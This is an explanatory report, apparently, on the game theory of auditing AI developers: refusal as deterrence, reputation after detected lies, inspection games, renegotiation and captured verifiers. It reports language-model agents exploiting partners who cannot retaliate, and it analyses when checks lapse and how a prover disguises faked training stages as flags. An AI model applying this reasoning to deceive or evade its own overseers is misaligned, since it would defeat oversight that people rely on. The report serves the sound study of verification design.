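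The noise margins in Burnat and Davidson's simulation show how much averaging can help. Suppose each report is based on 1,000 cases, and a developer overstates a score of about 0.5 by 0.02 every time. With ordinary sampling error, a test of a single report catches this about one time in four. Applying the same test to each of the twelve reports would also flag 46 percent of honest developers at least once.

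Suppose the auditor tests only the average error over the twelve reports. The margin shrinks by a factor of the square root of 12, from 0.031 to about 0.009. The auditor then catches the persistent overstatement 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest developers over the three years. This calculation assumes that the errors in different reports are independent. If the same flawed test produced all twelve reports, averaging would not remove the error.

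A review is poor at catching a single lie, because one overstatement of 0.05 among twelve reports moves the average by only 0.004, well inside the margin. A developer whose first eleven errors happen to cancel out could also overstate the last score by about 0.1 and still expect to pass. One that has already failed has no reason to be honest until the review ends. The punishment also arrives late, and at δ = 0.95 a loss twelve quarters away counts only 54 percent as much as the same loss today.

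Reviews therefore suit noisy measurements that a developer might misreport slightly every quarter, such as benchmark scores or incident counts. A single-detection rule is better when the auditor has near-certain proof of a deliberate lie, such as a message telling staff to delete a failed test. Averaging would obscure that proof, and there is little error to average out. If such proof wrongly implicates an honest developer only once in a thousand quarters, permanent refusal works as long as the auditor finds proof of at least about 16 percent of lies. An auditor can use both rules, refusing permanently when it has such proof and sending doubtful scores to a review.

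### How people treat apparent cheating

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people respond when they cannot tell a mistake from a betrayal. Its 384 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main versions, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when it had reversed their own move but never whether it had reversed their partner's.

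The table shows the version with the largest gains from cooperation. Leniency means still cooperating right after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness means cooperating again after punishing the partner.

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Leniency | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiveness | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% |

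Many subjects explained afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error, which was sensible. At an error rate of 1/8, two players who both mean to cooperate will see at least one defection in 23 percent of rounds, so grim trigger breaks down after about four rounds on average. Given how the other subjects played, grim trigger would have earned 24.0 points per game. A strategy that waited for three rounds in a row with a defection before giving up on cooperation would have earned 29.2, and one that punished only after two defections in a row, then forgave, would have earned 29.7. In the two versions with the smallest gains from cooperation, grim trigger earned less than always defecting. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

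An auditor should be careful about copying this leniency. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, in each version of the game where cooperation could be an equilibrium, a player who defected in the first round to exploit lenient partners would have earned slightly more than with any strategy the subjects used. The subjects didn't find this strategy, but a company with a lot at stake probably would.

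Suppose that in the auditing example e = 0.02, and the auditor excuses the first finding but refuses permanently after the second. A developer that is always honest can expect a payoff of 18.5, while one that lies every quarter until the first finding and is honest from then on can expect 25.9. The first finding lowers an honest developer's expected payoff by only about 4, and a lie raises the chance of that finding by 23 percentage points, so a lie gains the developer 3 and brings an expected loss of 0.87. Leniency did little harm in the laboratory because errors were common and few people abused it, but in this example errors are rarer and the temptation to lie is large.

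### Language models as players

Developers and auditors may eventually leave some of these decisions to AI agents, so it matters how language models respond to an apparent breach. The best-known result comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Its tendency not to cooperate persisted through most changes to the wording and the units of payment.

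This looks like grim trigger, but it could also be selfish play in a game with a known end. The researchers had told GPT-4 that the game had ten rounds, and a purely selfish player who knows which round is last should defect throughout. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which maximised its own score. When they instead told it, in one sentence, that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again, as a person might.

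Other early models behaved differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more than people do. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found that cooperation depended heavily on the instructions. Two GPT players told to care about fairness cooperated almost all the time over five rounds, but cooperation fell below 20 percent when one of them played against a player told to be selfish.

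Tests suggest that newer models can state the theory but can also misapply it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments in which each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and recorded the models' reasoning. In one match with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini cited the right considerations, including the danger of setting off mutual defection, but argued for opening with cooperation based on an expected length of four rounds. The correct figure was 1.33. With that game's payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, and here it was 25 percent.

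The mistake made Gemini more cooperative than its interests justified. An agent that underestimated the length of an audit relationship would lie when honesty served it better. In Sajja and Zimmermann's contract experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol often withheld the last payment, which suggests that at least some newer models do notice when the other side can no longer retaliate by refusing future business.

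## What one detected lie reveals

So far, this report has treated permanent refusal as a punishment that the auditor has to carry out even when it suspects that a finding was a mistake. But an auditor may refuse simply because, after the finding, it no longer expects the developer's next report to be true. In that case it refuses in order to protect itself, whether or not the refusal deters anyone.

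*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) separates two ideas that economists call reputation. In the first, everyone knows the developer's payoffs, and "reputation" describes an equilibrium in which auditors accept its reports until they catch a lie. In the second, auditors are unsure which kind of developer, or "type", they face, so its past conduct is evidence about its future conduct. A committed type follows a fixed rule, such as always reporting honestly, regardless of its payoff, while a strategic type lies when lying gives it a higher payoff.

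### The odds after a finding

The simplest case has two committed types, one that always reports honestly and one that always lies. Before any checks, the auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the developer is the lying type, so the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much likelier a finding is against a liar than against an honest developer. With q = 0.25 and e = 0.02, that ratio is 12.5:

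0.25 × 12.5 = 3.125, which is a probability of 3.125/4.125, or about 76 percent.

A second independent finding multiplies the odds by 12.5 again, to 39, and raises the probability to about 97.5 percent. If both findings come from the same faulty test, the second raises the odds much less. If e = 0, an honest developer never triggers a finding, so a single finding proves that the developer is not honest.

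| Chance of a lying type before any finding | After one finding | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 61% |
| 5% | 40% | 89% |
| 20% | 76% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 93% | 99.4% |

As in a single round, accepting a report is worthwhile only while the chance of a lie is below w/(w + L). If a false acceptance loses ten times what a true one gains, that limit is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. One finding puts the chance of a lie above the limit in every row of the table. There may still be a 24 percent chance that the developer is honest, but the auditor would lose 7.3w on average by accepting its next report, so refusing is right even though it will sometimes be unfair.

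A detected lie makes the threat of refusal more credible because it gives the verifier reason to expect further lies, which under pure deterrence was only an assumption.

An auditor with these stakes should not have accepted the developer's first report either, because the 20 percent probability of a lying type was already above the 9 percent limit. It needs some clean examinations first. Because the auditor examines only half the reports, e = 0.02 means that it wrongly accuses 4 percent of the honest developers it examines, while half of all lies pass. A clean examination is therefore 0.96/0.5 = 1.92 times as likely for an honest developer as for a lying one, and it divides the odds of a lying type by 1.92. Two clean examinations lower the probability from 20 percent to 6 percent, but a single finding of a lie cancels the effect of nearly four clean examinations.

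Reports that the auditor never examined don't change the odds that a developer is honest. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) includes this distinction in a model of a firm and its inspector. In the model, a period without an audit gives no evidence about the firm's conduct, while a clean audit makes it more plausible that the firm is committed to compliance. Customers therefore learn little from a developer's claim of five years without a finding unless they know how many of its reports anyone examined.

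### When the record is long and clean

If a developer's last eight examined reports, covering about four years of filings, were all clean, the chance that it always lies is about 0.14 percent. One finding raises this to just 1.7 percent, so an auditor relying only on this probability would attribute the finding to a test error and keep accepting reports. A second finding raises the chance to 17 percent, and the auditor would then refuse the developer's reports.

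Deterrence requires refusing to excuse even a first detected lie, because a developer that can count on being excused once gains by lying until it is caught. Deterrence and what the lie reveals about the developer both support refusal when the developer has a short or mixed record, but they conflict for the developer with the best record.

The calculation also leaves out strategic developers, which would lie if they benefited from it. As long as the threat of refusal deters a strategic developer, it reports honestly and its record looks exactly like a committed developer's. Clean examinations are therefore only weak evidence against a strategic developer, though they are strong evidence against one that always lies.

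A correct finding against a strategic developer also doesn't mean that it will lie every time. Lying isn't worthwhile at the example's figures, so if a strategic developer lied, the auditor probably had one of the figures wrong. Perhaps the temptation was well above 3, or the developer cared less about later years than the auditor thought. If that is still true next quarter, the old threat will fail again and the auditor is right to refuse. If the temptation was temporary, the threat may work as before.

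### Four results about reputation

Four papers from 1982 to 2004 established most of what economists know about such records. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a chain store that faces a known number of potential competitors, one after another. Each competitor sees all earlier moves before deciding whether to enter its own market. If it enters, the store can either fight, which costs both sides money, or give way.

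If everyone knows that fighting loses money, the chain store will not fight the last entrant, because there are no later ones to deter. It then gains nothing by fighting the second-to-last entrant, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one, back to the first. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, since it implies that even a hundred fights in a row should not deter the next entrant.

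Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store prefers to fight. A store that dislikes fighting will then fight anyway while many markets remain, because giving way once would reveal that preference. If an entrant would lose as much from a fight as it would gain by entering unopposed, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store prefers to fight is enough to keep entrants out while more than ten markets remain.

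In auditing, honesty plays the role that fighting plays for the store. The developer gives up something now to protect what others believe about it. For most of the game, both types of store would fight, so a fight is no evidence of the store's type, and the entrants' estimate stays at one in a thousand however long the record grows. Likewise, a long clean record can show that a developer had reasons to be honest without showing that it is committed to honesty.

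In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, entrants treat one retreat by a store as "proof" that it is weak and never change their minds. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that this is partly an assumption, because Bayes' rule gives no answer when a store does something that neither type was supposed to do. It also depends on entrants seeing every move correctly, and an auditor with a positive e cannot be sure of doing that.

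*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981), whose journal version appeared beside Kreps and Wilson's article in 1982, reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. In its model, an ordinary store always loses by fighting, but entrants allow a small chance that it fights by habit, and each entrant has alternatives that only it knows. Again, one failure to fight permanently ruins the store's reputation for fighting. A store will accept larger losses to protect that reputation when it has more markets ahead and discounts later profits less. How well a developer's clean record predicts its next report thus depends on how much future business the developer still expects.

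Both models depend on entrants considering a particular committed type possible. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9* of his MIT course that a small chance of a store that always gives way would change nothing. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) removed much of this dependence. In its model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once, and in the standard version everyone sees exactly what that player did in the past. The opponents may consider any number of types possible, provided they give some positive probability to the one the player would most like to imitate, which here is a developer that always reports honestly. A patient enough developer then earns nearly as much in every Nash equilibrium as if it could publicly bind itself to honesty, which rules out the bad equilibrium in which auditors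 refuse everything forever.

The proof bounds how often auditors can refuse a developer that is in fact honest every quarter. With the ten-to-one stakes, an auditor refuses only if it puts the chance of an honest report below 10/11. When the report turns out to be honest after all, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the committed type by at least 11/10. If that probability starts at μ, it can't rise above 1, so the number of refusals n must satisfy

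μ(11/10)ⁿ ≤ 1, or n ≤ ln(1/μ)/ln(1.1).

For μ = 1 percent, this allows at most 48 refusals. If they all come first, the developer's total is still at least 0.95⁴⁸ × 20 ≈ 1.7, far below the 20 it would earn if auditors trusted it from the start. At δ = 0.99 the guarantee is 62 out of 100, and it approaches the full amount as δ approaches 1. The guarantee is therefore strong only if the developer is very patient or auditors begin with a fairly good opinion of it.

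After enough honest reports, these auditors eventually expect more of them, but they need not conclude that the developer is committed. Mailath describes an equilibrium in which both committed and strategic firms behave well under grim trigger. If 10 percent of developers are committed, 85 percent are strategic and 5 percent always lie, the first honest report rules out the liars and raises the probability that the developer is committed to 10.5 percent. Further honest reports don't change that probability, because committed and strategic developers both report honestly.

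Two assumptions fit auditing badly. The opponents must be able to learn what the developer did even in periods when they distrusted it, whereas an auditor that refuses a report may never examine it. Levine and Fudenberg themselves note that the bound changes when different strategies can look the same from outside. The opponents also play only once each, while a real auditor may return every quarter. Wolitzky explains that the theorem can fail against a patient opponent, who may suspect that the developer will be honest only until someone trusts it. No number of honest reports filed under distrust can remove that suspicion. (Some versions with noisy public evidence escape the problem.)

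The fourth result comes from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), which showed that a strategic player cannot keep up a reputation for commitment forever when others observe its conduct imperfectly. The result assumes that the player's type never changes, that every signal can follow every action, and that enough signals would reveal how the player behaves. The behaviour must also be something a strategic player would abandon if the game had only one round, as honesty is in the auditing game. Under these conditions, if the developer is strategic, others' belief that it is committed falls to zero with probability 1.

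After eight clean examinations, auditors are so confident in the developer that one bad signal hardly changes their view, and an occasional lie does almost no harm to its reputation. The developer therefore lies now and then, and over a very long time the findings add up until everyone knows it isn't committed to honesty. With perfect observation this need not happen, because a single lie would expose the developer at once, and fear of exposure can keep it honest indefinitely.

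This is consistent with the 1989 bound. As Cripps and colleagues explain, the bound holds initial beliefs fixed and applies as players become more patient, so their payoffs depend mostly on a long opening stretch of the game. The later theorem holds patience fixed and describes the distant future. It doesn't establish when the reputation will disappear, which may be too late to matter to anyone. Still, an auditor with noisy tests should not treat a long clean record as a reason to check less, because a developer with such a record loses less from its next lie.

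Short memories create a related problem. In a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, which Wolitzky summarises, opponents see only a limited number of past periods. A strategic player exploits them whenever the visible record is clean, and their trust then rebuilds slowly until the player exploits them again.

### Why refusal tends to last

Under belief-based refusal, the auditor does not plan to refuse forever and would accept again if the chance of a lie fell below 9 percent. But if it stops examining the developer's reports, a probability of 76 percent today will still be 76 percent in ten years. If the developer lost its standing through a false alarm, the auditor has no way of learning this, from the developer or otherwise.

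An auditor's refusal to deal with a developer can also make the developer behave as badly as the auditor feared. Few people want to deal with a partner who has a bad reputation, so that partner may rationally give up on improving because too few others would notice, even though the same partner would work hard to keep a good reputation (Levine 2021, *The Reputation Trap*). Two developers with identical payoffs could therefore behave quite differently for years because a test went wrong for one of them.

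Firms in ordinary markets similarly lose customers quickly on imprecise information and win them back slowly. Fujiwara-Greve, Greve and Jonsson (2016) try to explain this pattern in *Asymmetry of Customer Loss and Recovery Under Endogenous Partnerships*. They find no clear reason for the slow recovery when customers and firms cannot leave each other. When customers can choose whom to deal with, fast loss and slow recovery can both be part of a simple, efficient equilibrium.

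### A trial with little at stake

An auditor can escape the deadlock by gathering evidence while little depends on the developer's word. It might accept reports only for a small release to a few low-risk customers, and examine every report. Five clean examinations would lower the chance that the developer is a lying type from 76 percent to 11 percent, and a sixth would lower it to 6 percent. Six quarterly examinations would take a year and a half. If deeper inspection could detect nine lies in ten, with the same 4 percent error rate, two quarters would be enough.

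The auditor pays for six examinations and goes without most of the benefit of the developer's work during them. Even at a tenth of the usual stakes, the auditor loses about 0.73w on average from the first trial report, because the developer is probably lying. An honest developer also has a 22 percent chance of failing at least one of the examinations by mistake.

Someone with less to lose may be willing to go first. Milgrom and Roberts expect an entrant with poor alternatives to be the first to challenge an untested store, since it risks little by finding out how the store responds. Later entrants learn from the outcome without taking the same risk. Similarly, a customer with a harmless use for a model could accept a distrusted developer's reports while others watch, as long as somebody examines those reports and shares the results.

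A trial can't separate committed developers from strategic ones. At a tenth of the stakes, a lie gains the developer 0.3. In the last quarter of the trial, it would also raise the chance of failure by 46 percentage points, for an expected loss of about 6.3 if failure means permanent refusal. Any strategic developer with figures like those in the example will therefore behave perfectly during the trial. Once the auditor restores it to full standing, a lie would again gain it 3.

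Passing a trial is therefore a good reason to believe that a developer can be honest when honesty is in its interest, but the auditor still has to make honesty in its interest after the trial. Continuing to examine every report would help. With q = 0.5 and e = 0.04, the threat of permanent refusal is worth about 5.0 if the auditor examines every report and 3.17 if it examines half. Raising the stakes in steps would test the developer under more realistic temptation, but each step also increases the loss from a failed test.

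### When the managers change

All these calculations assume that a company's type is fixed. Lukyanov suggests that a firm's commitment might come from internal requirements that the inspector doesn't control. Such requirements can outlast any one executive, and so can a bonus scheme that rewards staff for launching on time whatever the tests show. But if one executive ordered the lie and the board has dismissed them, the old finding is much weaker evidence about the next report. A new owner could also make the company more honest or less honest.

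Suppose turnover gives the company a new type, new managers have a 5 percent chance of taking over each quarter (once in five years on average), and 20 percent of new managements are the lying type. If the auditor can't see these changes, its estimate of the chance that a refused developer is the lying type falls from 76 percent to 40 percent after five years and 27 percent after ten. An auditor that loses only twice as much from a lie as it gains from the truth could accept again after seven years with no new evidence. One that loses ten times as much never could, because the estimate never falls below 20 percent.

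If the auditor can see that the change is real, it immediately lowers its estimate to 20 percent and needs only two clean examinations instead of six. This gives a developer a reason to dismiss someone and announce a fresh start, so the auditor would want to know who approved the false report and whether those people still have influence.

Turnover also changes what a good record is worth. Cripps and colleagues concluded from their theorem that models of lasting reputations need some way to renew uncertainty about types. Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson did this in 2012 by letting the player's type change at random. Wolitzky reports that even a small chance of change restores long-run reputations, because others never become completely sure of the player's type.

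With the 5 percent turnover rate and an examination every second quarter, the chance of a lying type climbs back to about 3.7 percent before each new examination, however long the clean record. A finding then raises it to about 33 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the developer with eight clean examinations and a fixed type. At ten-to-one stakes, an auditor that accounts for turnover should therefore refuse after a single finding, even after a spotless record.

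## Whether the verifier will check, and will refuse

The detection probability is 0.25 only if the auditor examines half the reports. Each examination costs the auditor k, and if the threat of refusal works, the developer is honest and there is nothing to find. The auditor would therefore save money by not looking. But then q is 0, and once the developer realizes this, it can gain 3 from a lie without risk.

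Game theorists call this an inspection game. It has no equilibrium in which each side does the same thing every time. If the auditor always examines, the developer is honest, so the auditor stops examining. The developer then starts to lie, and the auditor starts examining again. In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor examines and the developer lies at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

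Suppose the auditor examines a share x of the reports, so that q = x/2. The developer is indifferent between lying and honesty when g = qδV. An indifferent developer earns no more by lying than by being honest, so good standing is still worth V = 20, and

3 = (x/2) × 19, which gives x ≈ 0.32.

Suppose that catching a lie is worth B to the auditor, perhaps because a client pays a bonus for it. If the developer lies in a share y of its reports, an examination costs k and earns B with probability y/2. The auditor is therefore indifferent between examining and not examining when y = 2k/B. With B = 40k, the developer lies in 5 percent of its reports. Even an auditor that loses ten times as much from a lie as it gains from the truth would still accept the reports, because it would do so as long as no more than 9 percent were lies.

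The mixed equilibrium responds counterintuitively to changes in payoffs. If the temptation doubles to 6, the auditor examines 63 percent of reports instead of 32 percent, but the developer still lies 5 percent of the time. If examinations cost half as much, the auditor examines no more reports than before, but the developer lies only 2.5 percent of the time. Punishing the developer more harshly mostly reduces the auditor's work.

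The auditor may also gain nothing from catching a lie. If the developer is a type that always lies, a finding protects the auditor from later lies. But if the developer would have been honest 95 percent of the time, an auditor that follows grim trigger ends a profitable relationship as soon as it finds a lie. B is then negative unless an outsider pays for findings, so the auditor would rather not find the lie.

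One solution is to make examinations visible. Suppose a public lottery picks half the reports, and everyone can see whether the auditor examines those. If it skips one, both sides expect lies and refusals from then on. Skipping saves k now but forfeits future business worth 19(w − k/2), so an auditor as patient as the developer will examine the chosen reports as long as k is below about 1.8w. Unfortunately, outsiders can see whether a team spent a week at the company much more easily than whether it read the files.

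### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to pay strangers to train AI models. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a "prover" trains a model for a reward and, after each stage, publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's current state. Verifiers then pick a few stages at random, ask for the saved states before and after each one, and repeat the training to see whether they get the same result. The protocol fixes the random choices in training beforehand, so it allows no discrepancies. An earlier design tolerated small ones, and attackers exploited that tolerance.

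Zhao and colleagues analyse checks of this kind, assuming that verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", a proper check always passes honest work, and every check costs something. They prove that, under these conditions, no scheme of rewards and fines has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one without randomising) in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest. If the prover is certain to be honest, a verifier that reports "success" without checking gives the same answer as a diligent one, so it receives the same pay and saves the cost of checking.

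A bonus for catching cheats doesn't solve this. Verifiers can earn it only when somebody cheats, so they check less as the protocol gets better at deterring cheating. If the bonus is 100 times the cost of repeating one stage, verifiers in the basic protocol do best by not checking whenever fewer than 1 percent of provers cheat.

Zhao and colleagues get around the theorem by giving verifiers something to find in honest work. The prover secretly selects some training stages and trains each with one of two alternative sets of random choices. These stages, called flags, are still valid training and don't harm the model. A verifier earns a reward for each flag it identifies. There are two kinds of flag because, with only one, a verifier could report "flag" whenever the normal replay failed, without finding out whether the stage was a flag or a fake. Several verifiers examine the same stages independently,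 and the protocol fines those whose answers disagree with the majority.

Suppose one stage in five is a flag and the reward per flag is 20 times the cost of repeating a stage. A diligent verifier then earns 4 times that cost per stage on average and spends 1.1 times that cost. By the formula in the paper, diligence is the best policy as long as fewer than about 4.8 percent of provers cheat, including when none do. The result assumes that at most two of five verifiers collude. A prover can also disguise a faked stage as a flag. Verifiers catch this half the time if all five are honest and one time in eight if two are working with the prover.

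In the auditing example, planted errors could replace the real lies in the mixed equilibrium. With B = 40k, the auditor is willing to examine reports if 5 percent of them contain something to find. A regulator could have a harmless false entry planted in that share of reports and pay the auditor for each one it finds, so the auditor would keep checking even if the developer never lied. The regulator would need the developer's help to plant the entries and would have to keep their location secret from the auditor. The entries would also have to resemble real lies, because the auditor will get good at finding the kind of error it is paid to find.

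Repeating a stage of training can settle some claims definitively, but not much of what AI developers claim. For example, rerunning a few hours of computation can't confirm that training gave a model no reason to work against its overseers. For such claims, planted errors may keep the auditor checking without making it any better at judging the claims.

### When audits become rarer

Auditors may also check less as they come to trust a developer. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a sender that may be committed to honesty and a receiver that may be committed to checking every time. Everyone sees whether the receiver checks, but a deception stays hidden unless a check reveals it. One detected deception ends the relationship. In equilibrium, the receiver checks less as it becomes more confident that the sender is honest, and the sender deceives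 only when it doubts the receiver's vigilance. If the receiver skips even one check, it reveals that it is not committed to always checking.

The auditing example illustrates why checks taper off. With B = 40k, an examination is worthwhile only if at least 5 percent of reports are false. If the auditor is 90 percent sure that the developer is committed to honesty, a strategic developer would have to lie half the time to make examinations worthwhile. Once the auditor is more than 95 percent sure, they wouldn't be worthwhile even if a strategic developer always lied. The auditor then stops examining reports, and a strategic developer can lie every quarter. The auditor is acting sensibly given its own costs, so if the public wants a minimum rate of examination for trusted developers, someone else will have to require it and pay for it.

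Lukyanov also predicts that relationships will tend to end in clusters, soon after bursts of inspection, and argues that a temporary suspension can produce the same cutoffs for checking and deceiving as ending the relationship. The second claim warrants some caution because it relies on a condition for the sender to be indifferent that does not follow from the paper's own equation for the sender's payoff. The auditing example suggests a weaker claim, that the auditor can replace expulsion with suspension if it checks more often. Permanent refusal deters lying if the auditor examines 32 percent of reports, but with a 20-quarter suspension it has to examine 49 percent.

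An auditor may also be willing to check but unable to. Lukyanov's *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or short of capacity. In the paper's numerical example, an inspector short of capacity audits in 2 percent of periods, while a functioning one audits in 20 percent with low effort and 80 percent with high effort. An audit catches nine violations in ten. The firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, and detection also ends the relationship.

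If the firm ignores the future, it violates whenever it thinks the chance of an audit is below 22 percent. Suppose it initially considers the two kinds of inspector equally likely and assumes that a functioning inspector always makes a high effort. Bayes' rule then gives the following figures. The last column applies to a system with the same initial average audit rate but a smaller gap between the two kinds of inspector, who audit 10 and 72 percent of the time.

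| Missed audits in a row | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit | Expected chance with rates of 10% and 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 1 | 83% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 96% | 5% | 15% |

One missed audit is enough to tempt a firm that ignores the future to violate. After two, violating is the better choice even for a firm with δ = 0.95. A functioning inspector now expects violations and has a strong incentive to try its hardest, but its effort doesn't deter the firm, which thinks the inspector is probably not a functioning one. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

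These quick results depend on what the firm assumes about effort before the trap. At δ = 0.95, the theorem guarantees the trap in every equilibrium only after 1,396 missed audits in a row. Lukyanov presents that number as a sufficient bound, so the firm may start violating far earlier. An audit can also reverse the effect of missed ones, even if it finds nothing. If the firm still assumes high effort after two missed audits, an audit raises the expected chance of another from 5 percent to 51 percent.

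A regulator that has just lost staff can therefore restore deterrence only by carrying out audits that developers can see, not by announcing that it takes enforcement seriously. The last column of the table also suggests that a modest guaranteed rate of auditing may deter developers more than a high rate that the regulator can reach only in good years.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies checking by ordinary users. It defines trust as less frequent monitoring and simulates large groups of users and AI developers who copy whichever strategies are doing well. Some users always adopt a product and some never do. Others check each round and stop using a product that turns out to be unsafe. One kind of user checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds.

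The simulations mostly settle into one of three states: developers build safe products that everyone uses, unsafe products that everyone uses, or unsafe products that nobody uses. The first state is stable only if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of making it safe. The third is stable whenever unsafe products harm their users, however large the penalty is. This third state resembles the bad equilibrium of the auditing game.

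The cost of checking affects how users' and developers' behaviour changes over time. Bashir and colleagues set each side's benefit from an adopted safe product at 4, the cost of safety at 0.5 and the penalty at only 0.1. When checks cost little, all developers soon built safe products. When a check cost 0.5, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking once products were safe, developers then built unsafe ones, and users started checking again. When a check cost 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers responded by building unsafe products, and adoption collapsed.

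The cycles at the middle cost look like the inspection game played slowly by people who imitate others rather than calculate. The model assumes that every unsafe developer whose product someone uses is penalized, which is generous to regulators. A regulator that catches only one in four would need penalties four times as large to have the same effect.

### Starting afresh after a lie

Suppose the auditor checks and finds a lie. Permanent refusal would leave both sides with a payoff of 0, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the lie and return to honest reports. Subgame perfection does not rule out such an agreement, but a developer that expects forgiveness loses nothing by lying.

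Economists took up this problem in the 1980s. A review of Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) explains that after a breach, the usual punishments are often worse for everyone than some other way of continuing. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a future that is worse for both players than another future in the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this criterion in the auditing game because both sides prefer the future in which the developer is in good standing to the one in which the auditor has refused it.

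A punishment survives renegotiation only if it leaves the punisher better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheated can make amends by cooperating for a while as the other defects. Because the victim benefits from this, they won't agree to cut it short. Farrell and Maskin (1989) extend van Damme's result with a general theorem on sustaining cooperation when punishments that harm both players are ruled out.

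An auditor could use a similar punishment. Suppose that for eight quarters after a detected lie, it inspects every report before accepting it, deeply enough to catch nine lies in ten. The developer pays it 2 each quarter for this, twice what the developer earns from honest reports. The punishment works if it meets four conditions:

- **The developer stays honest during the eight quarters.** A lie now earns 4 only one time in ten, or 0.4 on average, compared with 1 for an honest report. The developer owes the fee either way.
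- **The developer doesn't walk away.** It loses 1 per quarter for two years and then regains good standing, which is worth 6.5 in total at the start. Leaving is worth 0.
- **The prospect deters lying in the first place.** A finding lowers the developer's future from 20 to 6.5. With q = 0.25 this threat is worth 3.2, just above the temptation of 3. Seven quarters would give 2.9, which is too little.
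- **The auditor prefers the punishment to a clean slate.** It does if the fee more than covers the extra cost of inspection.

If the developer can't pay more than it earns, the fee falls to 1 and the punishment has to last 20 quarters, the same length as an ordinary suspension. The auditor still receives honest reports throughout, which it wouldn't during a suspension.

The fourth condition depends on who receives the money. If the fee goes to the treasury, an overworked auditor gains nothing by insisting on two years of deep inspections and may well agree to drop them. The auditor may well do the same if the inspections use up nearly all of the fee, because the developer can then offer a small sum to skip them, which leaves both better off. The threat holds only if most of what the developer pays is a net gain for whoever decides whether to forgive.

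An auditor that profits from finding lies also has a reason to report lies that nobody told. Another body should therefore confirm a finding before the fees begin.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of when payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof, and replaced it with a correct proof that needs slightly stricter conditions. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, concluded that almost all two-player games with finitely many choices have at least one efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. An equilibrium is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other. Economists still disagree about which alternatives players could credibly propose to each other, and *Explicit Renegotiation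 in Repeated Games* calls the subject a longstanding challenge.

Renegotiation is a danger only when the auditor thinks the developer would be honest after a fresh start. The auditor may think this of a valued developer that has a long good record and a plausible excuse.

### Auditors that depend on the developer

An auditor that expects more lies may still keep accepting reports if it would lose too much by refusing. In the earlier example with ten-to-one stakes, the auditor loses about 7.3w on average by accepting the next report after a finding, so it will refuse unless its fee from the developer is worth more than that.

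This assumes the auditor suffers the harm from a false report, but customers or the public usually bear most of it. If the auditor bears only a tenth, its expected loss from accepting falls to about 0.5w, and a fairly small fee will keep it quiet.

Access can have the same effect as a fee. An evaluator that works inside a company for a few months, as Apollo Research's team does at OpenAI, may hope for another invitation. A customer that has built its business on one developer's model may find a year without it worse than the occasional false report. In each case, the verifier compares the loss from trusting a liar with the loss from going without the developer.

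The threat can still deter the developer if there is some doubt about whether the auditor will act. If the auditor refuses permanently after only some findings and ignores the rest, the threat's value falls in proportion. In the example, its value starts at 4.75 and must stay above 3, so the developer must believe the auditor will follow through at least 63 percent of the time.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies this worry to current proposals for private regulation in the United States. Under these plans, the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify that developers meet those goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. A Connecticut law sets up a pilot with up to five of them. Their certificates would help a company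 in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

In plans for private verification, the developer typically chooses and pays its verifier. A verifier that refuses to certify loses a client to a more relaxed competitor, so competition may lower standards, although supporters expect it to keep the quality of verification high. Supporters also argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster.

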